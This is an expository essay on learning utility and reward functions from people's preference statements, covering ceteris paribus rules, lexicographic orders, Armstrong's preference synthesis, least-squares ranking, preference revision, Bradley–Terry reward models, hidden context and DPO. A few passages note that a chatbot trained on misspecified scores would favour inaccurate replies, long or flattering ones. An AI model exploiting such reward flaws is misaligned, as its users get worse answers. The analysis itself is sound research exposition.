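Three of the five statements are enough to determine this ranking: polite is better than rude, brief is better than polite, and accuracy is better than brevity and politeness combined. McGeachie and Doyle use rules with the same pattern to show how much computation their method can require. Four such rules rank 16 outcomes in a single line. With twenty features, twenty rules would rank more than a million outcomes, and the longest path would pass through all of them. A shorter calculation exists in this case, since we can give the features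 weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. McGeachie and Doyle therefore leave open how hard the problem is.

*Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, a companion paper by McGeachie and Doyle, reduces the computation needed by dividing the features into groups whose preferences don't depend on one another. The method builds a small utility function for each group and searches for weights that combine these functions without violating any statement. If each feature in the running example forms its own group, the three unconditional preferences require only that every weight be positive. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 would work, but so would 1, 5 and 20, which make politeness by far the most important feature. The choice between these weights still has to be based on something other than the user's statements.

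Users could also state the weights directly. McGeachie's (2007) doctoral thesis, *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, adds statements such as "colour is five times as important as price". These specify how fast utility should rise with one feature compared with another. In one example, a laptop buyer named Mike prefers a $1,500 machine to a faster one for $2,000, later decides that the cheaper one is five times better, and then adds that a laptop's weight matters more than its price. Each remark narrows down the utility function. In our case, "accuracy is twice as important as brevity" would break the tie between the two middle replies in favour of the accurate one. But people may find such ratios harder to judge than simple comparisons.

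### What should an unmentioned outcome get?

Some outcomes may not appear in any comparison. McGeachie and Doyle illustrate this with seven outcomes. The first beats the second, the third beats the fourth, and the fourth beats both the fifth and the sixth. Nobody has compared the seventh with anything. Their four methods treat it very differently:

| Method | Score of an outcome | Score of the seventh outcome | Highest score |
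|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizing | steps on the longest path that starts there | 0 | 2 |
| Descendant | number of outcomes below it | 0 | 3 |
| Maximizing | steps on the longest path in the graph, minus steps on the longest path that ends there | 2 | 2 |
| Topological | position, counted from the bottom, in a line that respects every arrow | 1, but anything from 1 to 7 is possible | 7 |

The minimizing method starts every outcome at the bottom and raises it only when the user prefers it to something. The maximizing method starts every outcome at the top and lowers it only when the user prefers something else to it. Patel's pessimistic and optimistic algorithms differ in a similar way. The topological method allows no ties, so the seventh outcome's position depends on which of many acceptable orderings the program happens to pick.

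The descendant method has a less obvious bias. It gives the fourth outcome 2 points and the first outcome 1, although the user never compared them. The fourth scores higher only because the user named two outcomes worse than it and just one worse than the first. A user who made more comparisons about one topic could therefore unintentionally raise the scores of replies on that topic.

A conditional statement can easily leave out some outcomes. Suppose a user says only that, among accurate replies, brief ones are better than long ones. The statement doesn't cover inaccurate replies, perhaps because the user thought they were obviously bad.

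| Reply | Minimizing | Maximizing |
|---|---|---|
| accurate and brief | 1 | 1 |
| accurate and long | 0 | 0 |
| inaccurate and brief | 0 | 1 |
| inaccurate and long | 0 | 1 |

With the maximizing scores, a system trained to earn a high reward would gain nothing by choosing an accurate, brief reply over an inaccurate one, and would choose any inaccurate reply over an accurate, long one. The minimizing scores are safer here, but any reply the user forgot to mention scores no higher than the worst reply they did mention. If the user forgot an unusually good kind of reply, the system would have no incentive to try it.

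By convention, all four methods also ignore any feature that appears in no rule. If the rules cover only accuracy and length, a polite reply and an insulting one of equal accuracy and length get the same score.

None of these conventions contradicts the user's statements, so those statements can't show which is right. McGeachie and Doyle accept this and suggest ordering the unranked outcomes in whatever way is convenient. Wilson objects that building a single utility function involves "many arbitrary choices", so the result is very unlikely to match the user's real preferences. How much the choice of convention matters depends on the use. In the unconditional case, all four methods put the accurate, brief reply first, so a program that can always produce that reply never has to compare the unranked ones. A program that can't will rely on the convention to compare them, unless its developer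 leaves them unranked instead of giving every reply a single score.

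## What should be done when statements conflict?

Suppose a user compares three replies, x, y and z, to the same question:

| Reply | Accuracy | Brevity | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | best | worst | middle |
| y | middle | best | worst |
| z | worst | middle | best |

If the user prefers whichever reply does better on two of the three features, they prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. No utility function fits this cycle, and the graph algorithm for consistent statements can't produce scores from it. But the cycle isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out that one person who uses several criteria can face the same problem as a group of voters with different opinions.

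A developer who needs scores anyway can decide which feature matters most, find scores that come as close as possible to satisfying all three comparisons, or drop one comparison.

### Ranking the reasons

De Jongh and Liu (2006), in *Optimality, Belief and Preference*, took their method from optimality theory in linguistics. In that theory, a grammar consists of conditions in strict order of importance, and the correct expression is the one that does best on the most important conditions, even if it violates others. De Jongh and Liu apply the idea to Alice, who is buying a house. She considers cost, quality and neighbourhood, in that order, and counts the cost as good if it is within her budget and bad otherwise. We can write her reasons as

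cost ≫ quality ≫ neighbourhood

Later work calls such a list a priority base. To compare two houses, Alice goes down the list to the first property that only one of them has, and prefers the house that has it. If both are affordable but badly built, she chooses the one in the nicer neighbourhood.

This rule ranks all eight kinds of house. An affordable house with no other good feature comes fourth, just above an unaffordable house that is well built and in a nice neighbourhood. Likewise, the list "accuracy ≫ brevity ≫ politeness" produces the ranking in the running example. Every accurate reply ranks above every inaccurate one, so the statement about accuracy is true even on the strong reading. Brevity matters only when replies are equally accurate, and politeness only when they are also equally brief.

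In *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages*, Wilson and George (2024) study the same kind of ranking for features with any number of values. They call it lexicographic because a dictionary also orders words by the first letter that differs. For the three replies in the cycle, putting accuracy first gives the order x, y, z and overrules the preference for z over x. Putting brevity first gives y, z, x, and putting politeness first gives z, x, y. Each order keeps two of the three comparisons.

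The drawback of this method is that one feature overrides all the others. If a house is one dollar over Alice's budget, it ranks below every house within the budget, even the damp or noisy ones. OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT avoided such a strict order by putting truthfulness above helpfulness but allowing exceptions. Wilson and George acknowledge that lexicographic models prevent trade-offs between features. However, these models let them check in polynomial time whether a set of statements is consistent, even if some are ceteris paribus and others are strong.

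This check can report a conflict even when the user's preferences are consistent. The earlier user gives 4 points for accuracy, 3 for brevity and 2 for politeness, and their ceteris paribus statements force any lexicographic order to put accuracy first. If this user adds that they prefer an inaccurate, brief, polite reply (5 points) to an accurate, long, rude one (4 points), no lexicographic order of the three features fits all their statements.

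We can still describe this user with a priority base, because de Jongh and Liu allow compound properties. The list is:

at least two good qualities ≫ accuracy ≫ brevity ≫ politeness

It puts all eight replies in the user's order. De Jongh and Liu's results imply that any total preorder of finitely many options comes from some list of properties. So the problem is finding the right properties, not the rule, and the developer may not think of "at least two good qualities" without already knowing the user's ranking.

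Missing information is another difficulty. De Jongh and Liu describe three buyers who know that one house is cheap but know nothing about the other. The first buyer chooses the cheap house immediately. The second has no preference until they learn the other house's cost. The third has no preference yet either, but will choose the cheap house after learning that it is better built, because it is then preferable whatever the other house costs. A reward model that ranked accuracy first and followed the first buyer's strategy would favour replies that are easy to verify over replies that may be just as accurate.

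### Finding the closest scores

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong began a series of posts in 2019 about combining a person's many preferences into one utility function. Armstrong starts with partial preferences, which *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes as simple comparisons, each tied to the mental model the person was using. People also have preferences about their preferences, and Armstrong uses these to decide how to combine the rest.

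Armstrong first defined a partial preference much like a ceteris paribus statement, as a comparison between two values of some feature with the background held fixed. That definition can't express "the more people smile, the better the world is", which compares more than two levels. *Toy model piece #1* therefore uses a preorder of possible worlds. Four worlds in a chain from worst to best get utilities of −3, −1, 1 and 3. A world that the preference doesn't mention gets 0. For more complicated preorders, the method minimises the sum of the squared utility gaps between neighbouring worlds, while keeping the average gap fixed and never putting a worse world above a better one. If a preference runs in a circle, as in "Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast", all the worlds in the circle get the same utility.

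Armstrong soon replaced this model because preorders allow so many structures that turning them into utilities takes a complicated procedure. In *Toy model piece #4*, a partial preference links each world it covers to one worse counterpart, such as the same world with one fewer person. *Toy model piece #5* is about how to combine several partial preferences.

Suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z, x to z, y to v, and y to w, all with the same weight. An obvious method is to turn each preference into a small normalised utility function, with ½ for the better outcome, −½ for the worse one and 0 for everything else, and then add these functions up. The totals are:

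| Outcome | x | y | z | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 1 | 1 | −1 | −½ | −½ |

This has two faults. First, x and y tie, although the person prefers x to y, and y would overtake x if it also beat a sixth outcome. Second, the gap between x and z is too large. With only the preferences for x over y and y over z, x and z would be 1 point apart. Adding the preference for x over z, which already follows from those two, doubles the gap.

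Armstrong's replacement treats each preference as a request for a particular gap. If preference i ranks xᵢ above yᵢ with weight wᵢ, it asks for a gap of wᵢ points. The best utility function U is the one that minimises the total error:

Σ wᵢ · (wᵢ − (U(xᵢ) − U(yᵢ)))²

If one preference covers several pairs, Armstrong averages their errors before adding them to the total.

In the example, every weight is 1. We can put v and w exactly 1 point below y, so those two preferences cause no error. The other three can't all have gaps of 1, since the gap between x and z must equal the other two gaps combined. By symmetry, the gap from x to y should equal the gap from y to z. If we call it p, the error is

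2(1 − p)² + (1 − 2p)²

This is smallest at p = 2/3, so x and z are 4/3 apart. The first two preferences alone would put them 2 apart, and the third alone would put them 1 apart. The remaining error is 1/3.

Now suppose the person prefers z to x instead, which completes a cycle. The error becomes

2(1 − p)² + (1 + 2p)²

which is smallest at p = 0. All three outcomes get the same utility, and the error is 3, because each preference asked for a gap of 1 and got none.

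Each weight in this formula sets both how large a gap a preference requires and how much it matters if that requirement isn't met. Armstrong thinks these generally go together in people. But a user may be quite certain that one wording is slightly better than another, and this formula can't record a small gap that matters a lot. Armstrong applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences in *Full toy model for preference learning*, then says there may be a cleaner way to combine them.

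### What the scores leave out

Jiang and colleagues developed much the same calculation for ranking films, sellers and websites from incomplete ratings. Let Yₓᵧ be the average amount by which people prefer x to y, and wₓᵧ the number of people who compared them. The method looks for scores s that minimise the sum, over all pairs that anyone compared, of

wₓᵧ · (s(x) − s(y) − Yₓᵧ)²

This is least squares, the standard way to fit a line to scattered points. The best scores account for part of the data. Jiang and colleagues prove that the rest is purely cyclic, meaning that it consists of preferences running around loops. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the data. For three outcomes, with one comparison of each pair, we get:

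| Preferences | Sum around the loop | Gap between x and z | Squared size of the data | Part the scores express | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x over y by 1, y over z by 1, x over z by 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| x over y by 1, y over z by 1, x over z by 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 3 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| x over y by 1, y over z by 1, z over x by 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

We calculate the second column by going from x to y to z and back to x, adding each preference that points in our direction and subtracting each that points the opposite way. Jiang and colleagues call this sum the curl. If every preference has size 1, the absolute value of a triangle's curl is 3 for a cycle and 1 otherwise.

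The middle row has a remainder of 1/3 even though it contains no contradiction. This is because we recorded each "better" as "better by exactly 1 point", and if x beats y by 1 and y beats z by 1, x should beat z by 2, not 1. So if a developer records every statement this way, a remainder doesn't prove that the user contradicted themselves. If the developer knows how often people choose each option over another, they can use the logarithm of the odds instead. This is one of the measures that Jiang and colleagues consider, and in the Bradley–Terry model it equals the difference between the two scores. If people choose x over y 73% of the time, y over z 73% and x over z 88%, the logarithms are about 1, 1 and 2, as in the top row, and the remainder disappears.

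Jiang and colleagues regard the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If it is large, they say, the data may have no reasonable overall ranking. A developer who keeps only the scores loses this information, because three outcomes in a cycle get equal scores, just like three outcomes that people find equally good.

The remainder also shows where the conflicts are. Gourmets' combined preferences might be circular among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, even though nearly all gourmets prefer the second group to the first. These conflicts form triangles, and the ranking is reliable between the two groups but not within them. Longer loops can exist without any triangles. If people prefer x to y, y to z, z to w and w to x, but nobody compares x with z or y with w, checking triangles will miss the conflict. Jiang and colleagues'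 method separates such loops from triangular ones.

Least squares is also easy to compute. A traditional alternative, Kemeny optimisation, involves finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons, which is NP-hard. But least squares can reverse a preference that nothing contradicts. Suppose people say once that x is better than y, and five times each that y is better than z, z better than w, and x better than w. The order x, y, z, w satisfies every statement, but the best-fitting scores are 1.25 for x, 1.5 for y, 0.75 for z and 0 for w, so y ranks above x. This happens because the repeated statements would put y 2 points above w and x only 1 point above w, and they outweigh the single statement that x is better than y. Armstrong's newer formula behaves the same way if each repetition counts as a separate preference. The preorder version doesn't, because it never puts a worse outcome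 above a better one.

### Statements that never meet

Neither method can compare outcomes that no chain of statements connects. Armstrong divides the outcomes into linked groups and gives every group the same average utility. A reader of the first post objected with two statements: that more social connection is better when everyone has food, water and shelter, and that someone living in extreme poverty would prefer a country with a good safety net. The first compares good worlds and the second compares bad ones, so good and bad worlds get the same average utility.

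The same can happen with replies. Suppose a user says only that accurate replies should be brief and inaccurate ones long:

| Reply | Two separate statements | After adding "accurate is better than inaccurate" |
|---|---|---|
| accurate and brief | ½ | 5/3 |
| accurate and long | −½ | 1 |
| inaccurate and long | ½ | 2/3 |
| inaccurate and brief | −½ | 0 |

In the middle column, a long reply full of mistakes ties with the best reply and beats an accurate long one.

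Armstrong adds an explicit third preference, that extreme poverty is worse than having one's needs met. The last column shows that the same approach works for the replies, since the statement about accuracy links the two groups and gives the right order. Armstrong also notes that each partial preference is only a piece of the total utility. Unlinked groups get equal averages because no available information distinguishes them. That is a reasonable starting point, but people often leave out what they think is obvious, such as that accuracy is good. A developer should therefore look for unlinked groups and ask about them before using the scores.

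Another reader showed that the preorder version's results depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose one chain has four worlds, with utilities of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and another has three, with −2, 0 and 2. If we add two near-copies of the worst world to the second chain, differing only in the position of an atom, the utility of its best world rises from 2 to 4. That is now higher than the utility of the best world in the first chain, although neither world has changed. Armstrong replied that the tiny differences between the copies belong in a separate partial preference with a very low weight. This keeps the original order, but someone has to notice that the differences are trivial.

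### Changing the statements

The third approach is to revise the statements until they are consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson distinguished four kinds of preference change in 1995:

- Revision: the person acquires a new preference.
- Contraction: the person gives up a preference.
- Addition: a new alternative becomes available.
- Subtraction: an alternative drops out.

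Contraction and subtraction can both break the cycle between x, y and z. The user can give up the preference for z over x, or the developer can remove z if the chatbot will never produce it.

Revision is harder because a new preference may conflict with several old ones. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner imagine a streaming service that ranks an arthouse film above a biopic, and the biopic above a comedy. The user then says they prefer the comedy to the arthouse film. The service could move the comedy to the top or the arthouse film to the bottom. Each option reverses two of the three original comparisons, so neither is the smaller change. Because a new preference can be satisfied by moving either item, Hansson argued that revising preferences differs from revising beliefs, where theorists usually rank beliefs by how reluctantly a person would give them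 up.

Haret and Wallner prove that the same two candidates remain tied under any measure of distance between rankings that meets four mild conditions, such as treating all the films alike. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the user holds more firmly to "arthouse over biopic" or "biopic over comedy". So this approach also needs a ranking, but of comparisons instead of features.

Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, study how to remove as few preferences as possible. In their example, someone prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges, and oranges to bananas, then learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and starts to prefer them. This person has to give up the old preference for apples over bananas and at least two others. One way is to drop the preferences for pears and oranges over bananas, which puts bananas first. Another is to drop those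 for apples over pears and oranges, which puts apples last. The paper's algorithm always makes the first kind of change, raising the lower option, although nothing the person said favours that choice. It runs in time proportional to the number of options, but removing a whole set of preferences with the fewest possible changes is NP-hard.

People can also revise their reasons. In De Jongh and Liu's example, a house-buyer wins a million dollars in a lottery and now puts quality before cost. This change reverses four of the 28 comparisons between kinds of house, and the new ranking is automatically consistent. But we can only make such a change if we know the reasons as well as the ranking. Suppose one user's priorities are accuracy, then brevity. Another user cares first whether a reply is both accurate and brief, then about accuracy, then about brevity. Both rank the four combinations of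 accuracy and brevity identically. If each gives up their first priority, the first user ranks replies only by brevity, while the second user's ranking stays the same. A developer who stored only the rankings couldn't predict this difference.

Often the best revision is to qualify a statement. Suppose the user in the running example says that brief is better than long, all else being equal, but then prefers an inaccurate, rude, long reply to an inaccurate, rude, brief one. The original statement covers four matched pairs, and the new preference contradicts one of them. The smallest change is to give up only that pair, but this leaves the strange rule that brief is better unless the reply is both inaccurate and rude. Restricting the statement to accurate replies gives up two pairs, but is better if the user wants long replies because they make mistakes easier to find, since that reason applies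 to polite replies too. If the user instead objects only to rude replies that are also brief, restricting the statement to polite replies is better, and also gives up two pairs. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so the developer has to ask the user for the reason.

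## What does standard reward modelling make of the same comparisons?

A reward model trained on pairwise labels never receives the statement "brief is better than long", but its scores may still favour brief or long replies. Which reading of the statement do those scores correspond to?

### A model that sees only length

Take the user who gives 4 points for accuracy, 2 for brevity and 1 for politeness, and the older chatbot from the discussion of averages. Of its replies, 20% of the brief ones and 90% of the long ones are accurate, and half of each are polite. The developer repeatedly draws one brief and one long reply at random, and the user always picks the one with more points. The brief reply wins in two situations:

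- The brief reply is accurate, which happens 20% of the time. It then scores at least 6, and no long reply scores more than 5.
- Both replies are inaccurate, which happens 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the time. The brief reply then scores 2 or 3, and the long one 0 or 1.

In the other 72% of pairs, an inaccurate brief reply loses to an accurate long one. So brief replies win every comparison in which the other features match, but only 28% of random comparisons.

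Now suppose the reward model can see only the length of a reply. It has one score for all brief replies and another for all long ones, and the best fit is the gap d that predicts the observed win rate:

1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = 0.28, so d = ln(0.28 / 0.72) ≈ −0.94

The model penalises brevity, although this user prefers the brief reply in every matched pair.

The model's result matches the expected-value reading for this chatbot, on which "brief is better than long" was also false, but the two can differ. Raising the user's best reply from 7 points to 20 would reverse the averages, as before, but the user's choices would stay the same, and so would the learned gap of −0.94. The model has in effect learned whether a random brief reply beats a random long one more often than not. In the experiment with red and blue dots, this kind of count predicted people's answers less well than averages did.

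### The same user, four different answers

The learned gap depends on how the developer draws the pairs, and the table compares four methods. The "consistent" user always picks the reply with more points. The "noisy" user has the same utilities but chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities.

| Source of the brief and long replies | Brief wins, consistent user | Learned value of brevity | Brief wins, noisy user | Learned value of brevity |
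|---|---|---|---|---|
| older chatbot | 28% | −0.94 | 34% | −0.65 |
| all eight kinds of reply, equally often | 75% | 1.10 | 71% | 0.92 |
| improved chatbot, 90% accurate at either length | 91% | 2.31 | 81% | 1.44 |
| pairs matched in accuracy and manner | 100% | no finite value | 88% | 2.00 |

Standard reward modelling recovers the 2 points that brevity is worth only from the noisy user's matched pairs. The consistent user's matched pairs give no finite estimate, because a larger score gap always fits a 100% win rate better. Developers can keep the scores finite by penalising large ones.

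On the ceteris paribus reading, "brief is better than long" is true in all four rows, because the reading doesn't depend on how often each kind of reply occurs. The length-only model gives a different value in each row, and more labels from the same source would only reduce the uncertainty around that value.

Developers do worry about length, but usually about the opposite fault from the one we might expect a user to complain about. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, so reward models can learn length as a stand-in for quality. Training a chatbot on such a reward model then greatly amplifies a slight imbalance in the data. Other features have similar imbalances. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several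 widely used reward models. When only one response used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model with no other information would give structure 0.64 points and jargon 0.18, whether annotators liked these features or just the responses that happened to have them.

### Letting the model see accuracy

The obvious correction is to add the missing feature, accuracy. With both length and accuracy as inputs, a reward model fitted to the older chatbot's replies and the noisy user's choices gives about 1.8 points for brevity and 3.7 for accuracy. The sign is now right, but the values fall slightly short of 2 and 4 because the model still leaves out politeness, and its influence makes the user's choices look more random than they are.

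This works because some pairs separate the two features. In 26% of the pairs, both replies are accurate or both are inaccurate, and the brief one usually wins. If 1% of brief replies and 99% of long ones were accurate, only about 2% of pairs would match in accuracy, and the developer would need far more labels to estimate the value of brevity. If every brief reply were wrong and every long one right, the developer could learn only how much more accuracy is worth than brevity, however many labels they collected. Scores of 4 for accuracy and 2 for brevity would fit the choices equally as well as 1 and −1.

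Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use causal inference to state the general conditions. The reward model must capture every feature that influences the choice. The people who judge one kind of response must not differ in any unrecorded way from those who judge another. Every combination of features must also have some chance of appearing. Completeness and conciseness, in their example, rarely occur together, since a complete answer usually takes some space. These conditions are sufficient, though not always necessary.

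They also measured how reward models perform as two features become more correlated. They took responses already rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, and simulated a user who gave truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following ¾. The reward models saw the texts and the simulated choices, but not the ratings. As the correlation between the two features in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs from the same source fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the correlation was negative, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. A developer who tests a reward model only on data like its training data could easily miss this larger drop. The concern is realistic, since the two features have a correlation of 0.63 in the original dataset.

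A reward model normally receives the whole response as input. It can easily measure the response's length, but it has to infer from the text whether the answer is accurate. If it can't detect a subtle mistake, accuracy is partly hidden from it.

Some developers add a feature to the formula. Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark that compares the answers of different chatbots, can fit a Bradley–Terry model with a score for each chatbot and a term for the relative length of the two answers. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses this version to check that a new training method's advantage doesn't come from answer length. This version controls only for length, and *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting a single feature can shift the pressure to correlated features.

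### Two ways to ask what a reward model rewards

The same ambiguity returns when researchers examine a finished reward model. Suppose the model has learned our user's utilities perfectly, and we want to know how much it rewards brevity. We could take the average score of brief replies and subtract the average score of long ones. This gives 3.3 − 4.1 = −0.8 with the older chatbot's replies and 6.1 − 4.1 = 2 with the improved chatbot's. If we instead change only the length of each reply and measure the effect on its score, we get 2 for both chatbots.

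*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) recommends the second approach, using a language model to rewrite the responses. The rewrites also change things they shouldn't, such as correcting typos, so Reber and colleagues rewrite each response twice and compare the two rewrites. They tested the method on a program that scores how positive a film review is, whose scores should depend little on length. As they selected reviews to make length and positivity more strongly correlated, the simple difference in average scores suggested a large effect of length, while the rewriting method's estimate stayed near zero. On several leading reward models, the method also gave a much smaller estimate than the simple difference, and Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may come from the simpler measurement.

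The rewriting method estimates an average, so it is still weaker than the ceteris paribus reading, which requires the brief reply to win in every matched pair. When the effect of a feature varies, this average also depends on the sample, even if the pairs are perfectly matched. Ben, one of the three imaginary users in the proposed test of readings, gives brief replies 3 points more than long ones if both are accurate and 2 points less if both are inaccurate. Of the older chatbot's long replies, 90% are accurate, so making them brief raises his score by 2.5 points on average. Only 20% of its brief replies are accurate, so their brevity lowers his score by an average of 1 point compared with long versions. Reber and colleagues warn that these two averages can differ and that researchers should choose the one that suits their question.

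Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same rewriting method to compare reward models with people. For each of five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), three people judged each of 100 edited pairs. People tended slightly to prefer responses with less of these features, while the reward model preferred responses with more. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model.

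The imbalances in the training data don't fully explain this result. Structure was more over-represented than jargon among chosen responses, yet the reward models disagreed with people about structure in only about 15% of pairs, the lowest rate for any feature, and about jargon in more than half. Perhaps annotators really do like structured answers, in which case the models learned a real preference from that imbalance. Matched pairs can settle this, but the count of chosen responses can't.

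### When nobody recorded what drove the choice

A choice can also depend on missing information that isn't about the response, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they received, or what day it is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call all of this hidden context. They proved that if hidden context influences the choices, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in an equivalent way.

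The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, and that the model can give each response any score. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. The predicted number of wins always rises with the score, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. A penalty for large scores doesn't change the order.

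The length-only model has two alternatives, "brief" and "long", with win rates of 28% and 72%. The result can be more surprising with three alternatives. Suppose that 60% of users rank a short reply first, a medium one second and a long one last. The other 40% rank medium first, then long, then short. The reward model has no information about which kind of user made each choice.

| Reply | Chosen over short | Chosen over medium | Chosen over long | Average win rate | Fitted score |
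|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers the short reply to each of the others, but the medium reply gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to the long one. The fitted model predicts that 58% of users would choose the medium reply over the short one, but 40% would. If the developer removes the long reply, the short one gets the highest score.

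Adding near-copies of a reply can also change the ranking. If we add three replies almost identical to the medium one, its average win rate falls to 58%, because most of its comparisons are now ties with its copies. The short reply stays at 60% and now ranks first, although no user's preferences have changed. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard method can be sensitive to near-duplicates in this way, and proposed giving less weight to responses that resemble many others.

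*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small change in sampling reverses the learned ranking of two responses. Half the users give three responses 6, 1 and 4 points, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average, at 5 points. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two are equally common, the second response ranks first. If the third response's share rises to 4%, the first response overtakes the second, even with unlimited data. The ranking is this sensitive because users choose between the first two responses almost equally often. Shirali and colleagues also found a reversal when they applied the method to a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle, but it took a larger change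 in sampling.

If there is no hidden context and people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, sampling doesn't cause this problem, because the scores that fit one set of pairs also fit every other set.

### Win rates are not averages of value

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference between win rates and average value with an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point when the assistant mentions the grant and 20% gain 20, mentioning it gains 3.2 points per user on average. But only 20% of choices favour mentioning it, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave it out.

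The fitted scores do rank responses by average value if the hidden influences act like independent random noise with the same distribution for every response. That condition fails in the Pell Grant example, because a student's income matters a great deal to one response and little to the other. It also fails for the older chatbot, whose brief replies are usually inaccurate and whose long ones usually aren't.

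Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average value. A choice shows which response someone prefers, but not how strongly. If mentioning the grant were worth 2 points to the low-income students instead of 20, the average would fall to −0.4, but every choice would stay the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found an effect of hidden context in real training data. In one well-known dataset, some annotators judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, and developers often combine the two sets of labels. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one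 trained on both. This fits the theorem, since the combined data don't record which question each annotator was answering, but it doesn't show that the model ranked responses exactly by win rate.

In that dataset, the annotators' goal also influenced the prompts they wrote. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained models that received the goal as an input. When each goal appeared with only one kind of prompt in training, the models scored just under 55% on pairs that combined a goal with the other kind. Recording the hidden context is therefore not enough if it never varies independently of the rest of the data.

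The Borda result is an idealisation. A neural network's scores aren't independent, because changing the score of one response also changes the scores of similar ones. Datasets also rarely compare every response with every other. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) points out that when some pairs are missing, win rates and Bradley–Terry scores can give different rankings even if people choose exactly as the formula predicts. For example, a response compared only with weak ones can have a high win rate, but its Bradley–Terry score also depends on how strong those responses are. The theorem applies most directly to cases like InstructGPT's, where labelers ranked several responses to one prompt and the team trained on every pair.

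### A logic of training losses

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot itself on pairwise labels, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Both probabilities are measured against a frozen copy of the chatbot, called the reference model, and a response's implied reward is how much more probable it has become relative to that copy. Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, these implied rewards also follow the Borda ranking.

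Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, translate DPO and similar methods into propositional logic. Their starting point is the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The translation has four steps:

1. Reduce the loss to a ratio of probabilities. For CPO, a simpler relative of DPO with no reference model, this is the probability of the chosen response divided by the probability of the rejected one.
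2. Replace each probability with a statement of the form "the model counts this response as valid". The probability of the response becomes the probability that the statement is true.
3. Translate multiplication as "and", addition as "or", and subtraction from 1 as "not". The top and bottom of the ratio each become a formula.
4. Combine these two formulas into one core formula, with constraints on which cases count.

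For CPO, the core formula is "if the rejected response is valid, then so is the chosen one". ORPO, another relative of DPO, has the same core formula, although it is written quite differently. The two differ in their constraints. Suppose a model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.2. Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but these make the arithmetic easy. The table shows whether each case counts for the chosen response, against it, or both.

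| Chosen response valid? | Rejected response valid? | Probability | CPO | ORPO | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.06 | both | ignored | for |
| yes | no | 0.24 | for | for | for |
| no | yes | 0.14 | against | against | against |
| no | no | 0.56 | ignored | ignored | for |
| **Ratio of "for" to "against"** | | | 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 | 0.24 / 0.14 = 1.7 | 0.86 / 0.14 = 6.1 |

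The training objective is to increase the ratio. Without constraints, the ratio is already high, mostly because of the case where neither response is valid. A model could therefore do well on this version by making both responses unlikely.

DPO's core formula also mentions the reference model, and is equivalent to two rules:

- If the reference model counts the chosen response as valid and the new model counts the rejected one as valid, the new model should count the chosen one as valid too.
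- If the reference model counts the chosen response as valid but not the rejected one, the new model should not count the rejected one as valid.

Richardson and colleagues find these rules sensible but say that DPO's constraints are hard to justify from first principles. They calculate that up to 4.3 billion losses can be defined from the same four statements, most of them untested. In a small trial with a model of half a billion parameters, one new loss did slightly better than CPO, winning 52% of comparisons. The translation can suggest new training methods, but this result is too small to show that they are better in practice.

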